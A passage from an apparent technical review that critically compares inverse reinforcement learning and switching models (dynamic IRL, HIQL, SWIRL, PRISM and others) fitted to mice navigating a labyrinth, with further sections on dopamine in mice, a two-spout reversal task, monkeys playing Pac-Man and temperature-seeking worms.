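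A model could represent this with a constant reward if its state included the time since the last drink. The mice generally left the port while it was inactive, although many of their later visits came too early and earned nothing. Fitting such a model would show how much of the apparent change in motivation remains. A port without a time-out would test this more directly, because a mouse could stay until it had drunk enough, and the time it left would indicate when its thirst declined.

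### The number of maps and the discount factor

Ashwood and colleagues tried one to four maps and several values for each of the other settings. They chose among the fits by held-out log-likelihood and by how interpretable the results were.

| | Thirsty mice | Mice with water in the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Bouts selected | 200 | 207 |
| Largest distance between neighbours | 3 | 6 |
| Goal maps | Water, home | Explore, home |
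| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Random-walk setting $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For the second cohort, two maps gave the best predictions. For the thirsty mice, three maps predicted about as well as two, but the third nearly duplicated the water map, so the team chose two. The choice is sensible, and the water-then-home pattern doesn't depend on it, because the total reward over time was similar with either number. But since the team used interpretability to choose the fit, the clear meaning of the two maps is weaker evidence that the model is right.

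Wang, Ke and colleagues also ran dynamic IRL on the selected trajectories. They report a water map, a home map and an exploration map whose weight stayed low. The water and home maps reappeared in this separate analysis of the same data, but the third map was an exploration map instead of a second water map.

The discount factors are less certain because the team tried only 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. The best values for the two cohorts lie at opposite ends of this range, so better values may lie outside it. If a mouse six steps from a rewarding node wastes one step, it loses $\gamma^6$ times the reward for one second at that node. This is 12% of the reward with a discount factor of 0.7 and 94% with 0.99. The reward would have to be eight times as large with the lower discount factor for the mouse to lose the same amount, so the heights of the maps are not comparable between the cohorts.

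The best discount factor also depends heavily on the rest of the model, so it doesn't show that thirsty mice are less patient. For the second cohort, it was 0.99 in the dynamic model but 0.5 when the team fitted older constant-reward methods to the same bouts. Ashwood and colleagues chose the discount factor to improve the fit and don't interpret it as a trait of the mice.

If the team tried every combination of the values it lists, it compared at least 1,600 combinations for each cohort using only about 40 held-out bouts. It then used the same bouts to compare the winning model with the older methods, so the model's score is probably somewhat optimistic. The team fitted each combination from 2 to 10 random seeds but does not report how much the maps varied between seeds. According to the instructions for *dynamic irl*, a refit takes up to ten minutes on a laptop, so other researchers could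 measure this variation for the selected settings in an afternoon.

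## The same mice analysed with discrete switching

In the smooth model of Ashwood and colleagues, the wish for water can fade while the wish to go home grows. Later teams fitted the same recordings with switching models, in which the change is sudden. Zhu and colleagues used HIQL, Jha and colleagues used dDIRL, and Ke and colleagues used SWIRL. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) introduces a more recent model, PRISM. The table compares the main results for the thirsty mice.

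| Study and model | Data | What the class depends on | Discount factor | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues, dynamic IRL | 200 selected bouts | Time since the start of the bout (smooth blend) | 0.7 | Water, home |
| Zhu and colleagues, HIQL | The same 200 bouts | Previous class | 0.99 | Thirsty, tired |
| Jha and colleagues, dDIRL | Each mouse separately, about 15,000 seconds on average | Previous class | 0.6 to 0.9 | Water, plus exploration maps that differ between mice |
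| Ke and colleagues, SWIRL | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Previous class and location | 0.95 | Water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues, PRISM | The same 238 stretches | The trajectory so far, including the current action | 0.97 | Water, home, explore |

### Two classes on the selected bouts

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) is a Markov-chain model fitted by EM. To update a class's reward, it randomly samples steps according to their responsibilities and counts how often the mice took each action at each node. It then solves linear equations for a reward that would produce these frequencies.

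The reward has a separate value for every action at every node, so some reward can always reproduce the frequencies. The equations also leave one constant per node undetermined, the ambiguity Cao and colleagues described. Each class is in effect a table of action probabilities, and a good fit can't show that the mice were pursuing the reward computed from that table.

For the thirsty mice, one class's policy goes directly to the water port, and the other's goes from the port back to the entrance and stays there. Zhu and colleagues call these classes "thirsty" and "tired". Their labyrinth figures show each class's policy and where the mice spent their time, but not the reward. The policy is good evidence that the mice returned to the entrance, but an empty port would explain their return as well as fatigue would.

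For the mice with water in the cage, the classes are "exploring" and "tired". In the fitted chain, an exploring mouse is more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to keep exploring, so its average stay in "exploring" is under two steps, or two seconds in these data. That is very short for exploration, and it fits the suspicion that many of the selected bouts in this cohort were quick runs to the central junction and back.

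### Sudden or gradual changes

HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL in both cohorts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function may describe the changes better than a smooth one, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Dynamic IRL gives each location a single reward value, while HIQL gives each action its own. The team also compared the models on a simulated grid where an agent abruptly changes its goal, and HIQL with one class predicted better than dynamic IRL with one map. Neither of these versions can switch between goals, so at least part of HIQL's advantage on the grid does not come from switching.

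HIQL can also switch at a different moment in each bout, whereas dynamic IRL uses the same weights for every bout. Suppose mice turn for home after 6 seconds on half of their bouts and after 10 seconds on the other half. Dynamic IRL then has to blend the two goals between 6 and 10 seconds, however suddenly each mouse turned. A smooth model with separate weights for each bout would be a fairer comparison.

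The scores are also somewhat optimistic because the team ran each HIQL fit from 10 random starting points and kept the one with the highest score on the test data. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

The team chose K = 2 by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises every parameter. This choice may reflect the small amount of data. With four actions at 127 nodes, each further class adds 508 reward values. The 200 bouts contain roughly 4,000 steps, so by this count a third class would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 0.53 per step to improve the BIC. With the 119,000 steps in SWIRL's data, an increase of 0.025 per step would be enough. The two classes found with HIQL and the three found with SWIRL are therefore not necessarily conflicting results about the mice.

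### Longer stretches and a third class

Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's record of node visits into 238 stretches of 500 steps each. Because they did not select similar bouts, the main objection to the earlier analyses does not apply. They used 80% of the stretches for fitting and the rest for testing.

SWIRL extends the Markov chain in two ways. The probability of switching can depend on the mouse's location, as in the taxi model of Nguyen and colleagues, so a mouse can become more likely to change its goal at the water port. The reward can also depend on the last $L$ locations instead of only the current one. The team compared four versions:

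- I-1 has neither extension.
- I-2 has a reward that depends on the last two locations.
- S-1 has switching that depends on location.
- S-2 has both extensions.

S-2 had the highest held-out log-likelihood of the four. With K = 3, it returned one map with a high reward at the water port, one with a high reward at the entrance to the maze, and one that rewards most places other than the entrance. The model's input did not include the port's location, so it identified the correct dead end among 64 from the mice's movements alone. This is better evidence for a water class than the same result from selected runs to water, because the data contain whole stretches of the night.

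The "home" class is less clear. SWIRL's 127 states are the nodes of the maze, with no separate state for the cage, and its home location is the central junction. Mice pass this junction both when they leave the maze and when they cross between its halves. From any dead end, 32 of the other 63 dead ends lie in the opposite half. A mouse that picked its next dead end at random would therefore pass "home" about half the time without any wish to leave.

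Ke and colleagues note that mice sometimes passed the junction on their way to other nodes. They also accept home segments that stop at one of the next two junctions. The original recordings show when mice entered the cage, so researchers could count how many home segments ended with the mouse leaving the maze. If few did, "return to the centre" would be a better name for the class.

### More classes and longer histories

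The main text of the SWIRL paper reports that three classes fit best among two to five. The appendix differs slightly, with the score of S-2 levelling off beyond four classes. The fourth class splits exploration into two parts with similar maps, so the paper reports three for simplicity. Water and home also appear with four classes, which is evidence that they do not depend on the exact number of classes.

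The team also tried histories of one to four locations with K = 3. Longer histories gave better predictions, with the highest score at four locations ($L=4$). The maps and segments for three and four locations were similar to those for two. The paper shows how much the scores varied across ten runs, but not how much the maps varied. Its outlier rule only determines which runs the box plots mark as extreme, not which fits to exclude.

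The timing of the classes is less stable. On the same held-out stretch, S-2 produced fairly long segments that usually ended with a visit to the port or the centre. The other three versions switched more often and had some water segments without a visit to the port. Ke and colleagues take the longer segments as a sign that mice rarely change their decisions quickly, but only S-2 produced them, and no evidence from outside the model confirms when a mouse changed its mind.

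Simulations provide some support for S-2. The team generated 200 trajectories on a five-by-five grid. The simulated agent had a home reward and a water reward that it could collect only once per visit, and its chance of switching depended on its location. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately, and the two versions without location-dependent switching found the segments less reliably. However, the data were made to match S-2's assumptions, so they show that it works when those assumptions hold.

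### What a memory of two locations can do

The team concludes from S-2's performance that mice take at least two locations into account when they choose where to go. This doesn't follow from the model. As the paper writes the labyrinth reward, it depends on the current and previous locations but not on the action. The value of action $a$ in class $z$ is then

$$Q_z(s_t,s_{t-1},a)=r_z(s_t,s_{t-1})+\gamma V_z(s_{t+1},s_t)$$

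where $s_{t+1}$ is the node to which the action leads. The first term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. The second term doesn't contain the previous location, $s_{t-1}$. Within a class, a mouse in this model therefore chooses in the same way wherever it has come from.

The second location lets the model reward moves instead of places. For example, it can assign one reward to reaching the port and another to leaving it. In S-2's explore map, leaving the port has a value of 1.0, staying there 0.4 and arriving from elsewhere 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues relate these values to the port's 90-second time-out. But the model does not include the time since the mouse last drank, so it can't represent a mouse that waits for the port to refill.

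A history of three locations is the shortest that lets the choice depend on where the mouse came from. Ke and colleagues suggest that longer histories predict better because the mice don't know the whole maze and so rely on memory. The turning habits that Rosenberg and colleagues found would produce a similar improvement.

This matters for the classes because they can substitute for memory. Suppose a mouse walks the six steps from the centre to the port and the six steps back, passing the five nodes in between once in each direction. A single policy that depends only on the current node can do no better than give each direction 50%, so the ten choices at these nodes have a combined probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Two classes, one for going in and one for coming out, make almost every step predictable, but so would one policy that also uses the previous node to keep going in the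 same direction until it reaches an end.

The water and home classes might therefore partly represent the direction of travel. Direction alone doesn't explain why the mice chose the water port over other dead ends, which suggests that they were seeking water. But it could explain much of the home class, since a mouse at a dead end can only turn back. Testing a single class with a history of three or four locations would help separate the two explanations, but the paper's single-class model has no such memory, and its tests of longer histories use three classes.

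### One mouse at a time

Whereas the other studies pooled data from the ten thirsty mice, Jha and colleagues fitted a separate model to each mouse. They left out the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze, and recorded one location per second, which gave between 6,600 and 19,000 steps per mouse.

Their model, dDIRL, switches between reward maps according to a Markov chain, as HIQL does, but each map has one reward per location. The model is biased towards staying with the current map and towards similar rewards at neighbouring locations. The team tried one to four maps, and the held-out log-likelihood typically levelled off at about three.

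A water map appeared in all ten mice. Each fit used a different mouse, so this can't be the result of pooling, in which a few very thirsty mice could produce a class that the others hardly use. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a class is replicable, although the data come from a single experiment.

The other maps were less consistent. One group of mice had two maps with distinct patterns of exploration, while the other group had one dominant exploration map and used a third map only occasionally. Jha and colleagues describe the time outside the water class as exploration and do not report a home class shared by all the mice.

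The two groups may reflect real differences between mice or differences in the fits, since the team used each mouse's held-out data to choose the number of maps, the discount factor and the strength of both preferences. If a smoother map happened to score best for a mouse, that mouse would appear to explore more evenly. Fitting all ten mice with the same settings, and then fitting the two halves of each mouse's night separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

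### A neural network that assigns the classes

In a Markov chain, the chance of switching depends on the current class but not on how long the mouse has been in it or how often it has drunk. Sheng and colleagues wanted to allow for such influences. PRISM uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Each round of fitting has three steps:

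1. The network reads the mouse's location and action at each step and gives every class $k$ a weight $f_k$. The model multiplies this weight by the probability of the action under that class and rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the responsibilities.
2. The network trains to reproduce the responsibilities, with penalties for changing its weights too quickly.
3. HIQL's equations re-estimate the reward of each class.

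The team first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that becomes more likely to abandon its goal every time it hits a barrier. A Markov chain cannot count these hits, yet PRISM recovered the agent's two policies only slightly better than HIQL did. PRISM's errors were 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for the goal of giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for HIQL. The paper reports that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but its table gives a single-reward model a lower error, 2.06, for the original goal.

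On the mouse data, PRISM's three classes are water, home and explore. The water policy leads from the entrance to the port, and the home policy leads from the main junctions to the entrance. The explore policy has no clear target, and its choices are less decisive. As with HIQL, the classes are named for what the mice do in them, not for a location with a high reward.

The penalties also influence the segments because they discourage rapid switching. The team set them to 2.22 and 1.48 for the labyrinth but to zero in its other experiments, and it compared four settings for the mice. The chosen setting gives coherent segments whose boundaries match visits to the port and home. The smoothness of these segments is partly a result of the team's choice of penalties, so it isn't independent evidence that mice hold on to their goals.

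### No plateau at four classes

Sheng and colleagues say they chose three classes because the experiment has two obvious goals, water and home, and because the held-out score levels off from K = 4. The table shows the average score per step. If the scores are valid predictions, the last column converts them into the typical probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual choice.

| K | Held-out log-likelihood | Improvement | Typical probability |
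|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | – | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 | 59% |

The improvements get smaller after the third class, but the score doesn't level off at four. Going from four to six classes adds another 0.066, almost as much as PRISM's reported 0.08 advantage over SWIRL. The paper also notes in its discussion of limitations that the score keeps rising with K. The choice of three classes therefore can't be justified by a plateau, but one could still prefer three because the third brings the last large improvement or because the three are easy to name.

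The type of neural network matters even more. The scores in the table come from a simple recurrent network. With three classes, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) scored −0.627, slightly better than the simple network. A Transformer, the network behind most language models, scored −0.871, which matches the single-class score to three decimal places.

The Transformer had the same locations and actions as input, so it did not lack information. Its fit probably ended with three nearly identical classes or with one class accounting for all the behaviour. Whether PRISM finds separate classes in these mice can therefore depend on the type of network used, which has nothing to do with behaviour. The paper nevertheless describes all three types of network as improving with K.

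### Does PRISM predict the mouse's choices?

Another problem with the scores is that PRISM's network has already received the mouse's action at a given step when it assigns weights to the classes at that step. If the held-out score uses these weights, the model has information about the action before predicting it.

If a mouse turns left or right completely at random, no model that predicts each turn before seeing it can do better on average than giving each direction 50%, for a log-likelihood of −0.69 per turn. Now suppose PRISM has two classes, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes right 90% of the time. Its network receives each turn as input and gives all the weight to the class that favours that turn. Every turn then gets a "probability" of 90%, and the log-likelihood rises to −0.11 per turn. But left and right would each get 90%, which adds up to 180%, so these numbers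 aren't probabilities.

Holding out data doesn't prevent this, because the network also receives the actions in the held-out trajectories as input. The scores on training and held-out data are nearly equal (−0.638 and −0.646 for three classes), which makes ordinary overfitting unlikely but doesn't rule out this problem. Training may encourage it, since the network learns to reproduce responsibilities that the model has already adjusted for the action. More classes would also give the network more ways to match an action it has already been given, which could contribute to the steady rise with K.

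SWIRL's score instead comes from a forward recursion that starts with the class probabilities implied by earlier steps, predicts the next action, and only then uses that action to update those probabilities. PRISM's −0.65 and SWIRL's −0.73 are therefore not comparable if PRISM used its network's weights in the obvious way. Sheng and colleagues do not give a formula for the held-out score, so they may have computed it differently. The comparison also uses S-2, although SWIRL predicted better with longer histories.

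The effect may be smaller than in the example, because the penalties discourage the network from changing its weights at every turn. The team also reports that, in preliminary tests, a variant in which the class depends on the previous class and the previous step's observation had a comparable log-likelihood, but the paper gives no figure or scoring method. A simple test would be to compute the score with the network's weights shifted by one step, so that they don't depend on the action being predicted. Another would be to fit PRISM to a simulated mouse that turns at random.

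The variant's reward maps were less interpretable, although its log-likelihood was similar. Two versions of the model that predicted about equally well therefore gave different accounts of what the mice wanted. As with dynamic IRL, choosing the clearer maps makes their clarity weaker evidence that they are correct.

### Comparing the reward maps

Sheng and colleagues also write that their three classes match those of both SWIRL and dynamic IRL. The match with SWIRL is plausible, and both studies used the same 238 stretches. The match with dynamic IRL holds only for water and home, because PRISM was fitted to the thirsty mice and Ashwood and colleagues reported an explore map only for the mice that had water in the cage.

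Wang and colleagues compared reward maps more directly. Their model, MCD, describes behaviour as a combination of motifs, which are reusable patterns of movement. They took as given SWIRL's division of the labyrinth trajectories into water, home and explore segments. They then learned motifs common to all three classes and estimated how much each motif contributes to the reward in each class.

The resulting water map is highest at the port and along the route to it, and the home map is highest around the cage. The team calls the SWIRL maps "ground truth" and reports strong agreement with them. But MCD started from SWIRL's classes, so it couldn't have found a different number of classes or different switching times. The agreement shows that another method can extract similar rewards from the same segments.

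The team also gave the same segments to IQ-Learn, an existing method for inferring rewards, and its maps agreed less well with SWIRL's. The recovered reward therefore depends on the fitting method even when the classes and their timing are fixed.

As a further check, Wang and colleagues drew "perfect" maps by hand. The water map has a reward only at the port, the home map has one only at home, and the explore map has the same low reward everywhere. The MCD maps and the SWIRL maps both had a correlation of about 0.4 with these. This is weak evidence that the MCD and SWIRL maps resemble each other, because two maps that each have a correlation of 0.4 with a third can have any correlation between −0.68 and 1 with each other.

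The hand-drawn maps can't test the explore class on its own either, because the explore map has the same value everywhere, which makes its correlation with any other map undefined. The 0.4 correlation must come from the other two maps, or from all three joined together, in which case it also depends on how high the team set the explore reward.

The dynamic IRL maps are a somewhat more independent comparison, because that model doesn't use SWIRL's segments. They correlated highly with the SWIRL maps, which is evidence that a switching model and a smooth one both pick out the port and home. Wang and colleagues present the correlation as external validation, but it isn't an external check, because both sets of maps come from the movements of the same mice.

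The explore maps also differ at the water port, although both describe the same segments of the same trajectories. MCD's map is fairly even but has lower values near the port, which suggests that exploring mice avoid it. The team interprets this as a temporary suppression of the wish for water. SWIRL's map suggests that exploring mice still find the port attractive, because it gives a mouse that reaches the port from elsewhere a reward of 0.7, which Ke and colleagues call substantial.

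### What recurs across the analyses

Every analysis of the thirsty mice found a water class, whether it used selected bouts or long stretches, and smooth or sudden changes. The class also appeared in each animal when fitted separately. Neither HIQL nor dynamic IRL found one in the mice that had no water in the maze, which is stronger evidence for calling the class "water" than the maps alone.

A home class appears in all the pooled analyses, but the behaviour it covers varies. In HIQL it includes staying at the entrance, while in SWIRL it is movement towards a junction that mice also cross while exploring.

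Exploration is the least stable class. It is missing from the main analyses of the thirsty mice's selected bouts, splits in two when SWIRL has a fourth class, and takes different forms in different mice. It may be just the behaviour that the other classes don't explain, including turning habits. The inferred switch times also depend on the analysis, particularly on the model's memory and on penalties for rapid changes.

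All of these results come from one night per mouse in one maze, with the port always in the same dead end. Only three research groups produced them, one using dynamic IRL and dDIRL, another using HIQL and PRISM, and a third using SWIRL and MCD. The agreement between their models makes it less likely that the water class is an artefact of one algorithm, but it does not show that other mice, or the same mice on another night, would divide their time among the same three goals.

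SWIRL, PRISM, dDIRL and MCD have been applied only to the thirsty cohort of this experiment. Fitting them to the other cohort would be easy because the data are public. If one of them returned a "water" class for mice that could not drink in the maze, that class would have to represent something else, such as a common route. A new experiment could also move the water port halfway through the night. If a class represents a desire for water, its destination should change once the mice find the port's new location, while the home class should stay the same.

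## Other animals, and checks against brain and eye signals

The labyrinth analyses inferred rewards from the mice's movements alone. In other experiments, researchers also recorded a brain signal or where the animal was looking, or changed the rules partway through, which allows further external checks.

### Mice in an empty arena

Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL, their switching model, to mice wandering around an empty arena. The recordings come from a 2023 study by Markowitz and colleagues, who filmed the mice with a depth camera and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. An algorithm called MoSeq divided each video into "syllables", which are short, recurring movements such as pausing, walking, grooming, sniffing and rearing.

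Ke and colleagues kept only the nine most common syllables and merged consecutive repeats into a single step. This gave 159 sequences of 300 steps. They used 80% of the sequences for fitting and 20% for testing. The state is the current syllable and the action is the next one, so each class has a nine-by-nine table of rewards for going from one syllable to another. They did not use the dopamine recordings in the fit.

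The version that predicted best had five classes. The table shows how Ke and colleagues describe each class, when it was more common, and how strongly its reward table correlates with average dopamine levels.

| Class | Rewards | More common | Correlation with dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some transitions into pausing, along with other movements | Early | 0.40 |
| 2 | Little for pausing, very little for grooming | Early | 0.04 |
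| 3 | Pausing | Late | 0.18 |
| 4 | Sniffing | Early | 0.48 |
| 5 | Pausing | Late | 0.27 |

The two pausing classes became more common towards the end of the sequences. This agrees with Markowitz and colleagues' earlier finding that the mice slowed down over time, but both results describe the same movements.

It is less clear that the mice had five rewards, or even more than one. All the switching versions predicted better than the single-reward model, which scored −2.206. If this score is an average log-likelihood per step, the single-reward model did no better than random guessing among nine syllables, which scores −2.197. The team had merged repeats, so a syllable never follows itself, and random guessing among the other eight scores −2.079. The single-reward model apparently failed to learn even this rule, so it is a poor baseline.

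SWIRL also predicted behaviour better than an autoregressive hidden Markov model, which has no rewards and learns each class's transition probabilities directly. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps explain the behaviour. But a nine-by-nine reward table can reproduce any set of transition probabilities between nine syllables, so the rewards don't widen the range of behaviour that SWIRL can describe beyond that of the other model. The difference in scores probably comes from how the models were fitted.

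### How much the dopamine correlations show

Ke and colleagues conclude that dopamine reflects reward to some extent in classes 1 and 4. A correlation of 0.48 means the reward table accounts for 23% of the variation in dopamine, and 0.40 means 16%. In class 2, the table accounts for almost none. The paper gives no significance tests. If the 72 possible transitions between different syllables were independent, a correlation above about 0.23 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlations for classes 2 and 3 are below that threshold.

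The low correlations could mean that these reward tables are wrong, or that dopamine has less to do with reward in some classes. Ke and colleagues take the differences to show how dopamine's influence varies. They may be right, but if a high correlation is taken as support for a class and a low one as a finding about dopamine, the comparison can't count against the model.

Two further comparisons would make the check more informative. One would correlate dopamine with a well-fitted single reward, to test whether dividing the behaviour into classes improves the correlation. The other would correlate dopamine with how often each transition occurs. A model tends to assign a high reward to whatever the mouse often does, so a link between dopamine and common movements would produce a correlation even if the inferred rewards added no information beyond frequency.

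The correlation also depends on which of many equivalent reward tables the fit returns. With SWIRL's discount factor of 0.95, adding 0.95 to the reward for every transition into a pause and subtracting 1 from the reward for every transition out of one changes the table's correlation with dopamine but not the predicted behaviour.

Ke and colleagues also characterise classes 3 and 5 by high rewards for entering a pause and low rewards for leaving it. They interpret these classes as states that keep the mouse inactive. Part of the pattern could be arbitrary. The merged data also can't show how long a mouse stayed still, because a pause of any length counts as one step.

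*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compares inferred rewards with recorded dopamine. Its model estimates both the average reward and how much rewards vary. The estimated average rewards correlated with dopamine at around 0.3, close to the mean correlation of 0.27 across SWIRL's five classes, although the two papers may calculate the correlation differently.

The distribution of inferred rewards also resembled the distribution of dopamine fluctuations. This is less surprising because earlier evidence that dopamine signals in rodents are skewed motivated the model's form. Still, the two papers together suggest that rewards inferred from behaviour are modestly related to dopamine.

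### Why a longer memory made predictions worse

In the labyrinth, SWIRL predicted better when the reward could depend on the previous location as well as the current one, but in the arena, adding the previous syllable made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect their data preparation is responsible, because after merging, the time between two steps can vary a great deal. The previous syllable might have started less than a second ago or much earlier.

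Dropping the rarer syllables causes a similar problem. Suppose a mouse walks, scratches and then grooms itself, but scratching is not one of the nine syllables kept. In the prepared data, the mouse goes straight from walking to grooming. A model with a longer memory relies more on such false sequences.

The number of rewards may matter too. A separate reward for every combination of previous, current and next syllable requires 729 values per class instead of 81, for a total of 3,645 across five classes. The training data contain only about 38,000 steps, so many combinations must be rare. This is less of a problem in the labyrinth, where a mouse can reach each junction from only three neighbouring nodes.

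Even so, Ke and colleagues also suggest that the result reflects the mice themselves, whose next movement would then depend only on the current one. They recommend using SWIRL to test such hypotheses by comparing versions of the model. But if merging repeats can change which version predicts best, that version may reflect how the data were prepared more than the animal's memory. Refitting the recordings with fixed time steps and all repeats included would help separate these two explanations.

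The discount factor mattered less. Ke and colleagues got very similar results with 0.95 and with 0.7, the value Markowitz and colleagues had found to work best on these data.

### Mice choosing between two water spouts

Zhu and colleagues applied their switching model, HIQL, to an experiment in which the correct choice changed without warning. Nine thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and chosen correctly on 75% of the last 15. Each mouse took part in at least seven sessions of about 87 trials each.

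The model's state consists of the choices and results from the last three trials, which gives 64 possible states. The BIC supported either two or three classes. Zhu and colleagues chose three, which they found easier to interpret biologically. The mice were correct on 74% of trials.

| Class | After a correct choice | After an error | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploitation" | Usually repeats it | Usually switches | 86% |
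| "Win-stay" | Usually repeats it | Chooses at random | 64% |
| "Exploration" | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

The differences in accuracy are not independent evidence for the classes. A mouse that switches on every trial will be correct about half the time, because one of the two spouts is always correct. The best strategy is to stay after a success and switch after an error, so a class defined by that behaviour should have the highest accuracy.

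The timing of the classes is a better check. Exploration was most common just after the water moved and usually lasted only a few trials. Exploitation became less common at the same time and then gradually recovered. HIQL's input did not include when the water moved, but it did include the results of recent trials, and therefore the errors that followed a move.

Part of this pattern comes from the design of the experiment. The water moved only after a run of mostly correct choices, so exploitation was bound to be common just before the move. Even if a mouse drifted in and out of exploitation at random and ignored the moves, exploitation would be more common than average before each move and fall back towards the average afterwards. One could control for this by comparing with the times a mouse reached 75% before its twentieth trial, when the water did not move.

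The classes may also represent different beliefs rather than different rewards. A mouse that always wants water should stay with a spout that gives water and try the others when the water stops. Under the transplant model of Hüyük and colleagues, this would count as learning, with the goal unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that exploration after a move was more common when exploitation had been common before it. They interpret this as deliberate exploration by engaged mice, which fits a change in belief at least as well as a change in what the mouse wants.

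All nine mice have the same three classes, but the fitting procedure favoured this result. The team first fitted HIQL to the pooled data, then started each mouse's fit from that solution. This made classes easy to match between animals, but it also made each fit likely to settle close to the pooled solution. Fitting every mouse from random starting points would be a stronger test of whether the classes are shared, similar to the separate fits in which Jha and colleagues found a water map in all ten labyrinth mice.

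### Monkeys playing Pac-Man

In *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained two macaques to play a version of Pac-Man for juice. The monkeys used a joystick to steer Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding two ghosts. Special pellets called energizers made the ghosts edible for 14 seconds. If a ghost caught Pac-Man, the monkey had to wait before the characters returned to their starting positions. The data cover 3,217 games and almost 900,000 joystick movements.

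The researchers defined six simple strategies:

- *Local* moves towards the largest reward within ten tiles.
- *Global* moves in the direction with the most pellets in the whole maze.
- *Energizer* moves towards the nearest energizer.
- Two *evade* strategies, one for each ghost, move away from that ghost.
- *Approach* moves towards the nearest ghost.

Each strategy $a$ gives every direction $d$ a value $U_{a,d}$. The model adds these values, using a weight $w_a$ for each strategy:

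$$Q_d(t)=\sum_a w_a\,U_{a,d}(t)$$

A Boltzmann policy turns the sums into choice probabilities. Suppose the monkey can go left or right. *Local* gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0.2, while *approach* gives left 0 and right 1. With weights of 3 for *local* and 1 for *approach*, the monkey has an 80% chance of going left. If the weights are reversed, the chance is 10%.

The sum resembles the modular reward that Zhang and colleagues used for walkers, except that the weights can change during a game. Strictly speaking, this is not IRL, because the researchers set the values within each strategy themselves and inferred only the weights. They estimated the weights as follows:

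1. Cut the game into short windows at every change of direction and whenever Pac-Man eats a ghost or an energizer.
2. Estimate the weights in each window.
3. Join neighbouring windows with similar weights into K segments, using change-point detection as in the Lake Como study.
4. Estimate the weights again for each segment.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every K from 2 to 20, and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

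The last step doesn't penalise extra segments, so it tends to favour many of them. But in simulations, the procedure recovered the true weights.

The model predicted 91% of one monkey's moves and 90% of the other's, compared with 81% and 83% for a model with constant weights. The advantage was largest when the ghosts were edible (96% against 73%). Yang and colleagues report using cross-validation, but a segment's weights can only predict other moves from that same segment, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that the model could forecast which strategy a monkey would use next.

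One strategy usually dominated. The largest weight averaged 0.91, the second largest 0.27 and the third 0.09. Yang and colleagues conclude that the monkeys simplified the game by following one strategy at a time. The model could have assigned equal weights to several strategies, so this is evidence that the monkeys switched between strategies rather than blending them. Very short segments may exaggerate how much one strategy dominated, because a monkey that balances two aims over a handful of moves can easily appear to follow only one.

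### Where the monkeys looked

The team also recorded eye movements and pupil size, which the model did not use. The monkeys looked at pellets often under every strategy, especially *local* and *energizer*. They rarely looked at energizers except under the *energizer* strategy, and looked at ghosts most often under *approach*.

This is good evidence that the strategies correspond to something the monkeys were attending to. But distance may explain part of it. The monkeys chased edible ghosts mainly when the ghosts were near Pac-Man, and the analysis counted a monkey as looking at any object within one tile of its gaze. When Pac-Man was right behind a ghost, a monkey watching Pac-Man also counted as looking at the ghost. Comparing moments with the same distance between Pac-Man and the ghost but different inferred strategies would remove this effect.

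The monkeys' pupils widened briefly around changes of strategy. Pupil size is a common marker of arousal and surprise. The widening appeared in switches from *local* to *global* and from *global* to *local*, so a change such as a drop in the number of nearby pellets can't explain it. Yang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of the mental work of choosing a new strategy.

But the model allows a strategy to change only when Pac-Man turns or eats a ghost or an energizer. These events could themselves widen the pupils, especially those that bring juice. As a control, the team examined strategy changes that passed through a period when no strategy was clearly dominant, and found no widening. They aligned these recordings to the middle of that period, which need not coincide with any of these events. A stricter control would use turns and energizers after which the strategy stayed the same.

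The eye data also helped to distinguish planned catches from accidental ones. The team classified cases by whether the monkeys chased the ghosts immediately after eating an energizer or went on collecting pellets. Even before eating the energizer, the monkeys looked more at it and at the ghosts if they were about to make a planned attack. Their pupils were also smaller just before a planned catch than before an accidental one, which suggests that they expected to catch the ghost.

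The monkeys' most surprising behaviour was steering Pac-Man into a dangerous ghost on purpose. The only penalty for being caught was a short wait, and Pac-Man then returned to the start, which could be much closer to the remaining pellets. The distance to the nearest pellet fell considerably after these deliberate deaths, but not after deaths where the monkeys had been trying to escape. Their pupils also shrank before the deliberate deaths, as if the monkeys expected to be caught.

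Treating a strategy as a reward can be misleading. The model assigns the deliberate deaths to *approach*, so an analyst who saw only the weights might conclude that the monkey found ghosts rewarding. The monkey probably wanted the distant pellets and used the ghost as a shortcut to them.

### Fed and starved worms

Some studies begin with groups already known to differ. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied how the roundworm *C. elegans* responds to temperature. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms kept at 20°C without food avoid it.

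The researchers placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was cooler at one end and tracked them for an hour. They used three temperature ranges, 14–20°C, 17–23°C and 20–26°C. In the model, a worm's state is the current temperature and its rate of change, because worms have no map of the plate.

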